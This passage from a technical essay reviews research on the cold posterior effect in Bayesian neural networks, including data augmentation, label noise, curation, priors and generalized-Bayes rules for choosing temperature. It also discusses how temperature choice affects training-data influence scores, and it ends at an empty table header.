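Wenzel and colleagues first checked the sampler. On small networks with data drawn from the model's own prior, where T = 1 has to be optimal, their sampler agreed with a more exact one and both did best at T = 1. Changing the batch size on the two main tasks didn't remove the cold-posterior effect. The prior seemed a more likely cause. A typical network drawn from the standard Gaussian prior assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes, and the effect was stronger in larger networks. But changing the prior's variance didn't remove the effect, and they left the cause open.

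### Turning augmentation off

Wenzel and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, which replaces each image with a randomly altered view of it. They mirrored images at random and shifted them by a few pixels.

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) sampled similar networks without augmentation, using full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC computes every gradient on the whole training set and, like Metropolis sampling, accepts or rejects each proposed move. The CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training. At T = 1, the HMC ensembles were more accurate than single networks and than ensembles of 50 separately trained networks. On IMDB, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood of all the temperatures tested.

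Since the HMC runs never included augmentation, they can't show what it does. For that, Izmailov and colleagues went back to the code of Wenzel and colleagues and switched augmentation on and off. They also compared two ways of normalizing the network's internal signals, because the usual one, batch normalization, makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch:

| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
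|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | On | 87.46% | 91.12% |
| Filter response | On | 85.47% | 89.63% |
| Batch | Off | 86.93% | 85.20% |
| Filter response | Off | 84.27% | 80.84% |

Cooling raised accuracy by about four percentage points with data augmentation but lowered it by 1.7 and 3.4 points without it. Augmentation added six to nine points at T = 0.1 but only about one point or less at T = 1, the uncooled posterior. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the cold posterior effect was largely an artifact of augmentation.

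Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021) agreed in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* that augmentation can cause the effect but denied that it is the only cause. Their ResNet-20 showed no cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 or on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, until they turned augmentation on. But when they trained on random subsets of SVHN without augmentation, the effect appeared, and it was strongest for the smallest subset, of 4,096 images.

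Noci and colleagues also cite the IMDB result, which Wenzel and colleagues obtained without augmentation. This evidence is weaker than the subset experiment because the result is disputed. Kapoor and colleagues object that HMC showed no cold posterior effect on IMDB. Izmailov and colleagues also ran the original IMDB code with its default settings and reached 85.5% accuracy at T = 1, compared with the 81% that Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

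### Does a valid likelihood remove the effect?

Augmentation might cause the cold posterior effect by breaking the rules of probability. A sampler that sees a fresh view of each example at each step responds, over many steps, to the average loss over views. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* that this average doesn't correspond to a valid distribution over labels. Suppose a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one view and 0.1 on another. Averaging the two losses is the same as taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is 0.3. The wrong class also gets 0.3, so the two add up to 0.6 instead of 1.

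Nabarro and colleagues fixed this by averaging the network's outputs over views before computing a single loss. In the example, averaging the probabilities gives each class 0.5. One can also average the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities, but the result can differ when views disagree. If the two classes have logits of 10 and −10 on one view and −1 and 1 on the other, averaging logits gives the first class a probability above 0.999, while averaging probabilities gives it 0.56.

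Nabarro and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 with eight views per image, either fixed in advance or drawn afresh. The cold posterior effect persisted in three of the four combinations. It vanished when they averaged logits over fixed views, but that model performed clearly worst. They concluded that an invalid likelihood can't be the explanation. They also reversed the argument of Izmailov and colleagues. Since augmentation makes better classifiers, they argued, a model that includes it is probably closer to the truth, and the absence of the effect in models without augmentation may be the artifact.

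The experiment rules out one mechanism, but augmentation may still contribute to the cold posterior effect, which was minimal without augmentation in these runs too. A valid likelihood can also misstate how much information one image and its augmented views provide about the weights.

### What K views of one image are worth

Nabarro and colleagues argue against counting K augmented views of one image as K examples. A person labelled only the original image, so the K labels aren't independent. An image also has infinitely many possible rotations, and counting each as an example would make the prior irrelevant.

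*How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann, 2022) works out a case where the right answer is known. The task is to estimate an unknown mean from measurements whose noise has variance σ². Each measurement has K views, and each view is the measurement plus extra noise of variance τ². The K views share the measurement's original noise, so averaging them reduces only the extra noise and gives a variance of σ² + τ²/K.

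Take σ² = τ² = 1 and K = 10. A single view then has variance 2. The precision that one measurement and its views contribute to the posterior depends on how one counts them:

| Treatment | Precision contributed | Likelihood temperature that corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten views counted as ten examples | 10/2 = 5 | 5.5 |
| Average loss of ten views counted as one example | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Shared noise modelled correctly | 1/1.1 = 0.91 | 1 |
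| Original measurement without augmentation | 1 | 1 |

Counting an image's ten augmented views as ten examples overstates the evidence, so the posterior needs heating. If their average is counted as one example instead, the model treats it as if it were as noisy as a single view, which understates the evidence, so the posterior needs cooling. Bachmann and colleagues prove that both corrections lead to exactly the same distribution in this model. Whether the best posterior is called hot or cold depends only on whether the sampler's formula contains the number of views or the number of images.

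Researchers usually count the average over an example's augmented copies as one example, which is why they report cold posteriors. In this model, cooling gives each measurement almost the weight it would have had without augmentation, so it does not overcount the evidence.

More generally, if the errors on any two views of an image have correlation r, then K views are worth

K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

independent views. This is the effective sample size of one image. It equals K when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1, and for positive r it never exceeds 1/r however many views there are. Infinitely many rotations therefore needn't overwhelm the prior.

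The formula also limits how much cooling can be justified by augmentation. With 150 views and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 1.99, which justifies a temperature of about 0.5. A temperature of 0.1 requires an effective sample size of 10, so the correlation must be below 0.1. Such low correlations are possible if the labels contain almost no noise and the correct function's output varies a lot between views. But Bachmann and colleagues found that an untrained network's errors on views of the same image clustered strongly. If trained networks behave similarly, shared noise alone can't explain why Wenzel and colleagues needed temperatures below 0.1.

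Other experiments by Bachmann and colleagues support the idea of an effective sample size. If a network responds the same way to every augmented view of an image, those views should together count as one example, because the extra ones add nothing. They built networks from layers designed to respond consistently to mirroring and quarter turns, and compared them with an ordinary ResNet-20. Adding quarter turns to the augmentation made the best posterior substantially colder for the ordinary network but hardly changed it for the specially built one. In a version that was almost unaffected by the augmentations, counting each image once was nearly optimal. Adding random rotations of up to 10 degrees, which do affect this network's response, moved the optimum away from that count.

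In their test with a ResNet-20, the best temperature was the same whether they tempered the whole posterior or only the likelihood. They take this as a sign that augmentation distorts the likelihood and not the prior.

### Overstated label noise

A likelihood can also give the data too little weight by assuming too much noise. Suppose someone estimates a mean assuming a noise variance of 4 when the true variance is 1. Each measurement then gets a quarter of its proper weight, and tempering the likelihood with T = ¼ corrects this exactly. Adlam and colleagues (2020), cited by Noci and colleagues, found cold posterior effects of this kind in a regression model whose posterior has an exact formula, so poor sampling is not necessary to produce them.

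Standard classifiers have no equivalent of the noise variance that can be adjusted in a regression model. Kapoor and colleagues show the effect of this by ignoring the prior on the weights and treating all class probabilities as equally plausible beforehand. After one label is observed, the posterior average probability of that class is then 2/(C + 1) for C classes. With 100 classes, the model would assign a probability of only about 2% to the label of an image it was trained on.

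Tempering the likelihood turns the single vote into 1/T votes, so the average becomes (1 + 1/T)/(C + 1/T). For ten classes:

| T | Average probability of the observed label |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 55% |
| 0.01 | 92% |

The prior on a real network's weights changes these figures, but the direction is clear. Kapoor and colleagues argue that nearly every CIFAR label is correct, so a cold posterior represents people's beliefs about the data more accurately than T = 1 does. Augmentation makes the mismatch worse. If the average loss over ten views counts as one example, each view has a weight of one tenth, and the average probability of the labelled class, with ten classes, falls to 11%.

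They then replaced the standard likelihood with one that has an explicit setting for label noise. With augmentation and at T = 1, the new likelihood matched or exceeded the performance of cold posteriors. This is strong evidence that cooling compensates for a fault in the likelihood, since fixing the likelihood made cooling unnecessary. The user still has to choose the noise level, but its meaning is clearer than that of the temperature.

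### Curated labels

Aitchison traces the missing evidence to how people assemble image datasets. Suppose S people label each image independently, and the dataset keeps an image only if they all agree. Each published label then stands for S matching labels, whose joint probability is a single label's probability raised to the power S. A likelihood that counts the label once underweights the evidence by a factor of S, and a temperature of about 1/S compensates.

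To test this, Aitchison used Galaxy Zoo 2, a set of galaxy images with about 50 human classifications each, and compared 12,500 random images with the 12,500 on which people agreed most. Cooling helped on both, but it changed the test error by a factor of about three on the high-agreement images and by only about 20% on the random ones. In another experiment, Aitchison trained on CIFAR-10 images that had about 50 human labels each. The benefit of cooling was large with one label per image and almost disappeared when all the labels were used.

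The second result fits more explanations than it seems to. Fifty matching labels at T = 1 give the same likelihood as one label at T = 1/50. If a sharper likelihood improves predictions for any reason, such as overstated label noise, adding the other 49 labels will reduce the need for cooling.

Noci and colleagues object more directly that CIFAR-10 and SVHN are both curated, yet neither showed a cold posterior effect without augmentation. When they simulated curation, with neural networks as the labellers, the effect appeared only if they curated the test images as well as the training images. Curation can therefore contribute to the effect, but it doesn't explain the original CIFAR-10 result.

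### Priors and small datasets

Noci and colleagues used the subsets of SVHN to test the prior. The log-likelihood grows with the number of examples while the log-prior stays the same, so a bad prior should do the most damage on small datasets, which is the pattern they found. They saw the same pattern in a toy problem with two clusters of points, where the best boundary is a straight line. The cold posterior drew a simpler boundary than the posterior at T = 1, which suggests that the standard prior gives too much weight to complicated functions.

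But an undercounted likelihood would produce the same pattern. Suppose the prior for a mean is centred at zero with variance 1, and the analyst again assumes a noise variance of 4 instead of 1. The posterior mean is then n/(n + 4) times the sample average, when it should be n/(n + 1) times. These factors are 0.5 and 0.8 with four measurements, and 0.990 and 0.998 with 400. The gain from cooling shrinks as data accumulate, even though the prior isn't the cause. A stronger effect in small datasets is therefore consistent with a bad prior but doesn't show that the prior is responsible.

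Changing the prior has had mixed results. According to Noci and colleagues, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) improved predictions and weakened the cold posterior effect in fully connected networks by replacing the Gaussian prior with heavy-tailed ones, which allow occasional large weights. In convolutional networks, priors that link neighbouring weights improved predictions but, according to Nabarro and colleagues, made the effect larger. Kapoor and colleagues note that neither kind of prior removed the effect in convolutional networks trained with augmentation. They also consider the effect that Fortuin and colleagues found without augmentation very small, at about 0.25 percentage points of accuracy on one dataset. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that priors that depend on the data seem to weaken the effect in smaller models and strengthen it in larger ones.

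### Underfitting as the common condition

A chapter of *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), based on a paper by Zhang, Wu, Ortega and Masegosa, proves that the cold posterior effect can occur only if the posterior at T = 1 underfits. A misspecified prior or likelihood leads to the effect only if it makes the posterior underfit.

When only the likelihood is tempered, the covariance identity behind the BIF gives the effect of cooling on training loss. With β = 1/T, the derivative of the posterior average of the total training loss with respect to β is the negative variance of that loss. A variance can't be negative, so cooling never raises the average training loss. If cooling also lowers the loss on new data, the colder posterior is better on both, so the posterior at T = 1 was underfitting.

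Underfitting is therefore compatible with the other explanations, because each describes a possible cause of it. Averaging the loss over views, overstating label noise and ignoring the agreement of several labellers all weaken the likelihood, and a bad prior can pull the posterior away from the data. Lowering T counteracts all of these to some extent, so we learn little about what was wrong by finding a good temperature.

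### Where the debate stands

Later work has added causes instead of settling on one. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, published in November 2026, left augmentation out and compared seven approximate inference methods, mostly under four families of priors, at temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. The effect depended heavily on the method and hardly at all on the prior. It was pronounced for methods that fit an independent Gaussian to each weight and weak for methods that train several networks and push them apart. For the Gaussian methods, cooling may partly correct errors in the approximation, so the effect can arise without augmentation and even if the model is sound. The paper tested only simple priors with fixed settings, and it doesn't claim that priors are unimportant.

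The effect also appears outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) studied Bayesian deep Q-learning, in which an agent learns the value of its actions by trial and error. It compared five temperatures on a set of small video games, using 50 random seeds, and colder posteriors clearly performed better. Agreement between human labellers can't explain this, because the agent learns from rewards rather than human labels.

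Data augmentation is the best-supported cause of the CIFAR-10 result that started the debate. Four research groups have found that switching it off removes the effect, but they still disagree about the mechanism. The accounts of Bachmann and colleagues and of Kapoor and colleagues are largely compatible, since both hold that the usual treatment of augmented views gives each image too little weight. Augmentation is not the cause in every case, however, and Noci and colleagues' view that the effect has several independent causes fits the later evidence well.

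### Does better prediction make a temperature right for attribution?

None of these experiments measured influence scores. The argument that follows is an original inference from their results and from the covariance identity.

A temperature that improves prediction would also improve attribution if the model's only fault were that it counts every training example once instead of c times. The correct posterior would then be the one with its likelihood tempered at T = 1/c. The response to each example would be its covariance at that temperature multiplied by c. Since c is the same for every example, ranking the examples by covariance alone would give the correct order.

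The explanations above seldom satisfy this condition. Bachmann and colleagues note that each image should ideally have its own temperature, because views of some images are more alike than views of others. Suppose that, under the correct posterior, image A has a loss covariance of 0.04 with the query and should count twice, while image B has 0.03 and should count five times. The correct responses have sizes 0.08 and 0.15, so B matters more. A single temperature for all images ranks A first, even if it makes the predictions nearly perfect. Curation has the same problem if some labels represent more agreement than others. If the prior or the approximation is at fault, cooling the likelihood may improve predictions without making the examples' relative weights more accurate.

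The best temperature for prediction also depends on the test data. When Noci and colleagues simulated curation, models trained on the same curated set showed no cold posterior effect on the original test images but a clear one on curated test images. Similarly, when Izmailov and colleagues tested HMC ensembles on handwritten digits, those at T = 1 and T = 0.001 did almost equally well on clean images, but accuracy fell much faster at T = 1 when noise was added to the test images. Someone who tunes T by prediction would therefore choose different temperatures for different test sets, and the attribution scores could change as a result. Yet the effect that removing a training example has on a given query doesn't depend on which other images are in the test set.

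Prediction and attribution also use the samples differently, since prediction averages the models' outputs and attribution measures how their losses vary together. As T approaches zero, all samples converge on the best-fitting models. Predictions can remain excellent, as they did at T = 0.0001 for Wenzel and colleagues, but the loss covariances within any one non-singular optimum shrink to zero. At T = 1, Izmailov and colleagues found that individual HMC samples predicted worse than ordinary trained networks, although averaging all the samples' predictions did better. An ensemble can therefore predict well even when few of its members behave like the model whose behaviour one wants to trace.

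Attribution runs also use very different temperatures. In the CIFAR-10 retraining test by Kreer and colleagues, nβ = 200 corresponds to tempering the likelihood at an extremely hot T = 237.5. Lowering T to 0.1 would raise nβ to 475,000 and, with γ still at 10,000, reduce the damping ratio from 50 to about 0.02. The cold posterior studies provide no evidence about the effect of such a change, because their posteriors have no penalty for moving away from the trained weights.

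Counting augmented views as separate examples can change which training example ranks as most influential. If β and γ stay fixed and ten views of each image are counted as ten examples, nβ rises tenfold and the damping ratio falls tenfold. In the three-example model from earlier, lowering the ratio from 50 to 5 changes the top-ranked example from A to B. Anyone who computes influence scores for a model trained with augmentation should therefore report whether n counts images or views. An image's score should also include all of its views, because removing the image removes them all.

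A brief literature search found no study that varied the temperature and measured both predictive performance and the accuracy of influence scores, though one may exist. Without such a test, controlled for random seeds and damping as described earlier, better predictions at T below 1 are not evidence that influence scores are more accurate at that temperature.

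## Can generalized Bayes say which temperature is right?

Generalized Bayes, a branch of statistics, offers another way to choose a temperature. It updates beliefs with a loss function instead of a likelihood, and it treats tempered posteriors as legitimate in their own right. Statisticians in this field call the inverse temperature η, or the learning rate, which is unrelated to the step size in training. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* uses the field's terminology when it calls the localized posterior a Gibbs posterior, another name for a generalized posterior.

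### Updating beliefs with a loss

Suppose someone wants to know the median of a population, the value θ that minimizes the average of |θ − x|. They have prior beliefs about the median but no model of the population's whole distribution, so Bayes' theorem doesn't tell them how an observation x should change those beliefs. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, show that a rule for this update can be derived from a few simple conditions.

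The main condition is coherence: updating on x₁ and then on x₂ must give the same result as updating on both at once. In addition, a higher loss must lower the posterior probability, and a loss that is the same for every θ must leave beliefs unchanged. Adding a constant to the loss must make no difference. Finally, it must not matter whether one rules out some values of θ before or after the update. Only one formula satisfies all these conditions:

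posterior(θ) ∝ exp(−ℓ(θ, x)) π(θ)

If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, this is Bayes' theorem. If the model behind that likelihood is wrong, the posterior still describes beliefs about the θ that brings the model closest to the truth. This interpretation suits neural networks, since no setting of the weights is literally true.

The conditions also hold for the loss ηℓ, with any positive η. Updating on x₁ and then x₂ multiplies the prior by exp(−ηℓ(θ, x₁)) and then by exp(−ηℓ(θ, x₂)), which is the same as multiplying by both at once. Every η therefore gives a coherent posterior, so coherence can't determine which one to use. Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways of setting η but don't recommend one over the others. In their analysis of US election results, two reasonable choices of reference point gave 0.0036 and 0.0012, which they describe as quite stable despite the threefold difference.

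Current attribution practice doesn't fully meet the conditions for this argument. If the user holds nβ at 200, each of 1,000 examples has a weight of 0.2, but adding another 1,000 lowers every weight to 0.1, so the new posterior is not an update of the old one. Bissiri and colleagues also assume that the prior comes from information independent of the data, which isn't true of the localization term. The localized posterior therefore has the form of a generalized posterior but not its justification as a statement of belief. One can still use it to examine a trained model, but must then justify the choice of β by that use.

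### The scale of the loss

The θ that minimizes a loss also minimizes ten times that loss. The posterior, however, changes, because

exp(−η · cℓ) = exp(−(cη) · ℓ)

A reported η means little without the units of the loss, because multiplying the loss by c has the same effect on the posterior as multiplying η by c. For example, converting house prices from thousands of dollars to dollars multiplies every squared error by a million, so η must be divided by a million to keep the same posterior.

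A log-likelihood seems to avoid this problem, since η = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating. In language models, the problem returns with the choice of what to count as an example. The Pythia-14M test by Kreer and colleagues used 4,096 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the model predicts 1,023 tokens in each. Suppose that L is the average loss per token:

| What n counts | n | β that gives nβ = 800 | nβ at β = 1 | nβ at β = 1/log n |
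|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 4,096 | 0.195 | 4,096 | 492 |
| Tokens | 4,190,208 | 0.00019 | 4,190,208 | about 275,000 |

At nβ = 800, both rows describe the same distribution. But if someone takes β from a paper where n counts sequences and uses it with n counted in tokens, the effective sample size becomes 1,023 times as large. The common default β = 1/log n doesn't solve this, because with γ = 50,000 it gives a damping ratio of 102 when n counts sequences and 0.18 when n counts tokens. In the three-example model from earlier, A ranks highest at the first ratio and B at the second.

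Counting tokens matches the probability of a whole text, but it weights the evidence correctly only if the model is right. If the model makes related errors throughout a text, 1,023 tokens provide less information than 1,023 independent predictions.

### Why one can't estimate η like a parameter

Martin and Syring (2022), in *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, point out that the data carry no direct information about η. More data reveal the θ that minimizes the expected loss, but this θ is the same for every η, so the population has no true η to estimate.

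If the losses are positive, giving η a prior and updating it along with θ favours ignoring the data, because exp(−ηℓ) is largest at η = 0 whatever the data are. Bissiri and colleagues consider correcting this by multiplying the posterior by η^ξ, but the user then has to choose ξ instead of η. For example, with a flat prior on η and a total loss of 50, the most probable η is ξ/50, which is 0.2 if ξ = 10 and 2 if ξ = 100.

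Another option is to turn the loss into a full probability model. For squared error, η is then the noise precision, which one can estimate. But this brings back the assumption about the data's distribution that generalized Bayes was meant to avoid.

Data can help set η once the user has chosen a goal, such as accurate predictions or well-calibrated error bars. The published rules for setting η differ mainly in this goal.

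### What each rule optimizes

SafeBayes is a rule for choosing the temperature when the model is wrong. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) simulated regression data with noise of varying size and fitted a model that assumed constant noise. As they added data, the ordinary posterior put its mass on ever more complex models. In *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, Wu and Martin (2020) explain that this can happen because an average of several wrong models can be closer to the truth than the best single model, so the posterior need not settle on that model.

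For each candidate η between 0 and 1, SafeBayes goes through the observations in order. At each step, it draws models from the posterior given the observations so far and records their average loss on the next one. It then selects the η with the lowest total loss. Because SafeBayes scores the models individually, good averaged predictions can't compensate for poor individual models. This is an advantage for attribution, where each altered copy should resemble the trained model.

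Information matching (Lyddon et al., 2019) matches the width of the posterior to how much the best-fitting θ would vary between datasets. For one weight, let H be the curvature of the average loss and G the average squared gradient of a single example's loss. With a large sample, the posterior has variance 1/(nηH), and the best-fitting weight has variance G/(nH²) across datasets. These variances are equal when η = H/G.

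This reasoning also suggests how much weight each token in a text should get. If the model's token probabilities were exactly right, the gradients on different tokens would be uncorrelated, and η = 1 per token would be correct. If the gradients on every pair of tokens instead have a correlation of 0.01, the sum of the gradients over 1,023 tokens has 11.2 times the variance it would have without correlation, and η falls to about 0.09.

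With several weights, H and G are matrices, and a single η usually can't match them in every direction. Lyddon and colleagues use the compromise η = tr(HG⁻¹H)/tr(H). In *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence*, Onizuka (2026) derives two alternatives, tr(H)/tr(G) and d/tr(GH⁻¹), where d is the number of weights, and proves that tr(H)/tr(G) never exceeds Lyddon and colleagues' η. Holmes and Walker (2017) instead choose η so that real data change the prior as much, on average, as data simulated from the model would in an ordinary Bayesian update.

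Coverage calibration (Syring and Martin, 2019) aims to choose η so that a 95% credible region contains the best θ in 95% of datasets. The user resamples the data with replacement, forms a posterior for each resampled dataset, and counts how often its 95% region contains the estimate from the original data. If this happens less than 95% of the time, the user lowers η to widen the regions and repeats the test. Martin and Syring use 200 to 300 resampled datasets and 10 to 20 rounds. They warn that the resulting η suits only one coverage level, and that other objectives require a different η.

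In *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, Zafar and Nicholls (2024) compare the log-likelihood of the real data with that of data simulated from the fitted model. If the real data fit unusually well, the model has probably overfitted. Lowering η makes the fit more typical, but if η is too low, the real data fit unusually badly. They choose the lowest η that a statistical test doesn't reject at the 10% level. In their examples, which use a model of how words change meaning, this gave better predictions than ordinary Bayes. But they add that it is easy to construct cases where the rule fails.

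*Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025) uses held-out data to form a posterior for η. It treats prediction and parameter estimation as separate goals, which can lead to very different values of η even if the model is correct. Suppose a population has mean 1 and variance 1, the prior for the mean is a standard Gaussian, and ten observations average 1.2. With unlimited held-out data, the paper's formulas give η = 0.68 for prediction and 2.5 for estimation.

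In this example, moving from 0.68 to 2.5 raises the expected predictive loss by less than 0.01. Lee, Liu and Nicholls cite a more general result by McLatchie and colleagues (2025) that, with enough training data, predictions become insensitive to η as long as η stays bounded. In that limit, comparing predictions gives almost no information about which η is best. The cold posterior effect shows that neural networks can be far from this limit in practice.

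### How the rules performed in simulations

Wu and Martin compared four of the rules on simulated data. In one test, they fitted a regression that assumed constant noise, but the noise was ten times as large for the top 5% of values of one predictor as for the middle 90%. These are the averages over 1,000 datasets, with a target coverage of 95%:

| Rule | η with 100 observations | Coverage | η with 400 observations | Coverage |
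|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage calibration | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Information matching | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

With 100 observations, the largest η chosen by the rules was more than four times the smallest. Coverage calibration did best, which Wu and Martin note is unsurprising because it optimizes coverage. The rules agreed much more closely when the noise was only heavy-tailed.

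Another test estimated a cutoff, the change in a medical measurement that best separates patients who feel better from those who don't. The loss was 1 for each patient on the wrong side of the cutoff and 0 otherwise, so there was no likelihood. In the mildest of three versions, with 400 patients, SafeBayes chose an average η of 0.975 and its intervals covered the true cutoff only 58.8% of the time, down from 81.0% with 100 patients. With 400 patients, coverage calibration chose an average η of 0.292 and covered the cutoff 95.2% of the time.

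None of the four rules worked when Wu and Martin estimated the same cutoff with a badly misspecified logistic regression. In the most severe version, with 400 patients, coverage was between 22.8% and 29.0%. When they used the loss based on misclassified patients instead, coverage calibration achieved 96.4% coverage. The logistic model's posterior was in the wrong place, and changing η mainly affects the posterior's width, so the choice of loss can matter more than the choice of temperature.

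Onizuka's formula, tr(H)/tr(G), addresses the weakness of information matching. In a simulation with uneven noise and 100 observations, its intervals covered the true coefficients 91.9% of the time, compared with 45.3% for the rule of Lyddon and colleagues. On a dataset of 88 house prices, the formula took about 0.2 seconds, while coverage calibration took 132 seconds.

### An example in which two rules disagree

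Onizuka gives a simple example. Someone estimates two means from independent measurements with variances 1 and 5, using the loss ½‖y − θ‖². The curvature H is 1 in both directions, and the squared gradients in G average 1 and 5. The rule of Lyddon and colleagues gives

η = ½(1/1 + 1/5) = 0.6

while tr(H)/tr(G) gives

η = 2/(1 + 5) = 1/3

With 100 measurements and a flat prior, the posterior variance of each mean is 1/(100η), but the sample averages have variances of 0.01 and 0.05. One can then calculate how often a 95% interval contains each true mean:

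| η | Posterior variance of each mean | Coverage, first mean | Coverage, second mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 95% | 62% |
| 0.6 | 0.017 | 99% | 74% |
| 1/3 | 0.030 | 99.9% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 0.050 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The right η is 1 for the first mean and 0.2 for the second. The two rules give different compromises between these values, and neither is right for both means.

The disagreement hardly affects influence scores here. The curvature is the same in both directions, so the altered copies have precision nη + γ in both, and changing η multiplies the gradient term of every loss covariance by the same factor. The curvature term is the same for all training examples, so the examples keep the same ranking at every η, although a score near zero could change sign.

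When curvature differs between directions, the ranking depends to first order on γ/(nη). A rule for η does not determine this ratio until the user also chooses γ. Most of the rules treat the prior as minor because its effect fades as data accumulate, but in attribution γ is often large enough to determine which directions influence the ranking.

### Where β = 1/log n comes from

The default β = 1/log n has a derivation, but for a different purpose. Statisticians compare models by their free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the whole dataset, averaged over the prior:

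F = −log ∫ exp(−nL(w)) π(w) dw

This integral is hard to compute for a large model. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) replaces it with an average over one tempered posterior. Let F(β) be the same expression with nβL(w) in the exponent. F(0) is zero, and the derivative of F(β) is E_β[nL], the average total loss at inverse temperature β. The free energy F = F(1) is therefore the mean of E_β[nL] over all β between 0 and 1. Because E_β[nL] always falls as β rises, it equals this mean at exactly one β.

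Finding this β exactly is difficult, as *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) points out, but Watanabe derives its value for large n. If w₀ is the best set of weights and λ is the learning coefficient, then

F ≈ nL(w₀) + λ log n and E_β[nL] ≈ nL(w₀) + λ/β

The two have the same leading terms when β = 1/log n. Watanabe proves that this holds for singular models too, under certain conditions. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) describes a remaining error that need not vanish as n grows.

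The exact temperature also depends on the prior, which 1/log n does not account for. For a model with one weight, a total loss of ½nw² and 100 observations, a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1 gives an exact β of 0.207, close to 1/log 100 = 0.217. Raising the standard deviation to 10 lowers the exact β to 0.108.

Lau and colleagues adopted β = 1/log n for local sampling to estimate λ, not to estimate loss covariances. Differentiating the free energy with respect to the weights of two training examples gives the negative covariance of their losses at β = 1. Influence scores that describe the free energy therefore require sampling at β = 1, not 1/log n. In a non-singular model with 47,500 examples and no localization, sampling at 1/log n multiplies the gradient term by 10.8 and the curvature term by 116, relative to β = 1. Because these factors differ, the default temperature can change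 the ranking of training examples even without a γ term.

### Could these rules set the temperature for influence scores?

None of the rules was designed for this, and some can't run on a large network. SafeBayes needs a new posterior for each candidate η after every observation. In the CIFAR-10 test, that would mean 47,500 posteriors per candidate, one for each training image. Zafar and Nicholls consider the method infeasible even for hundreds or thousands of observations if each posterior takes hours to sample.

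Scoring the altered copies on held-out data takes much less compute, since it needs only one sampling run per candidate. But scoring the copies individually, as SafeBayes does, gives a trivial answer for the localized posterior. In the quadratic approximation, the copies' average held-out loss exceeds the loss at w∗ by ½ tr(H_test V), where H_test is the curvature of the held-out loss and V is the copies' covariance matrix. If the held-out loss curves upwards in every direction, this excess shrinks as β grows, so the coldest setting available would always score best, and there the loss covariances shrink towards zero.

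The formula of Lyddon and colleagues requires the inverse of G, which doesn't exist here because there are fewer examples (47,500) than weights (about two million). Onizuka's tr(H)/tr(G) doesn't require an inverse. One can calculate tr(G) from the lengths of the examples' gradients and estimate tr(H) by measuring the curvature along random directions.

However, the result depends heavily on which examples are used. Suppose a two-class classifier always gives its preferred class a probability of 0.99, and every image has the same effect on its weights. Ignoring the curvature of the network's own output, the formula gives η = 99 on the training images if the classifier is right on all of them, and η = 0.10 on new images if it is right on only 90% of them. The first value reflects how closely the network fits its training data, and the second reflects how overconfident it is. Neither value can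 be used to identify which training examples caused a prediction.

The check by Zafar and Nicholls could run on a large model because it needs only simulated labels and forward passes. But it relies on the posterior moving towards the prior as η falls, which worsens the fit to the real data. A localized posterior stays centred near w∗, so lowering β would not worsen the fit in this way.

Coverage calibration is the most promising candidate. A credible region for millions of weights would mean little in a singular network, but Martin and Syring let the region cover a single feature of θ, which could be the query's loss. The user would retrain the model on a few hundred resampled datasets and adjust the temperature until the copies' spread matched that of the retrained models. The same retrained models could be reused for every value of η, because only the copies around them change. This much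 retraining is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large language model.

Even a perfect match would not determine the ranking. In the three-example model from earlier, the query's loss has a variance of 0.00086 both at nβ = 200 with γ = 2,000 and at nβ = 92 with γ = 4,620. Any test based on the spread of the query's loss would therefore accept both settings or reject both. But B ranks highest under the first setting and A under the second, because the same total variance can come from different mixtures of sharp and flat directions. This mixture is often unimportant to Lee, Liu and Nicholls and the other statisticians, who ask how uncertain an estimate or a prediction is, but attribution scores depend on it directly.

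## Which settings best predict what retraining would do?

One could choose β and γ by experiment rather than from a general rule, by retraining models without certain examples and keeping the settings whose scores best predict the results. But "the effect of removing an example" can mean several things, and the best settings depend on which one the score should predict.

### Four estimands for one training example

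An attribution score can have at least four estimands:

- Single retraining: the change in the query's loss when one trains a new model from scratch without the example, using one random seed.
- Average retraining: the average of this change over many seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the batches.
- Local update: the change after a small step from the present weights that reduces the example's contribution.
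- Posterior response: the change in the query's average loss under a stated posterior when the example loses weight. The BIF, multiplied by β, measures this.

These can rank the same data differently, as the earlier three-example model shows. Its curvatures are 100 and 1, so training has a single optimum, but random batches leave each run at a slightly different point near it. The table gives the rise in the query's loss after removing each example, to first order. The values are multiplied by n, except those for the local update, which are per unit of step size:

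| Estimand | A | B | C | Order, most helpful first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
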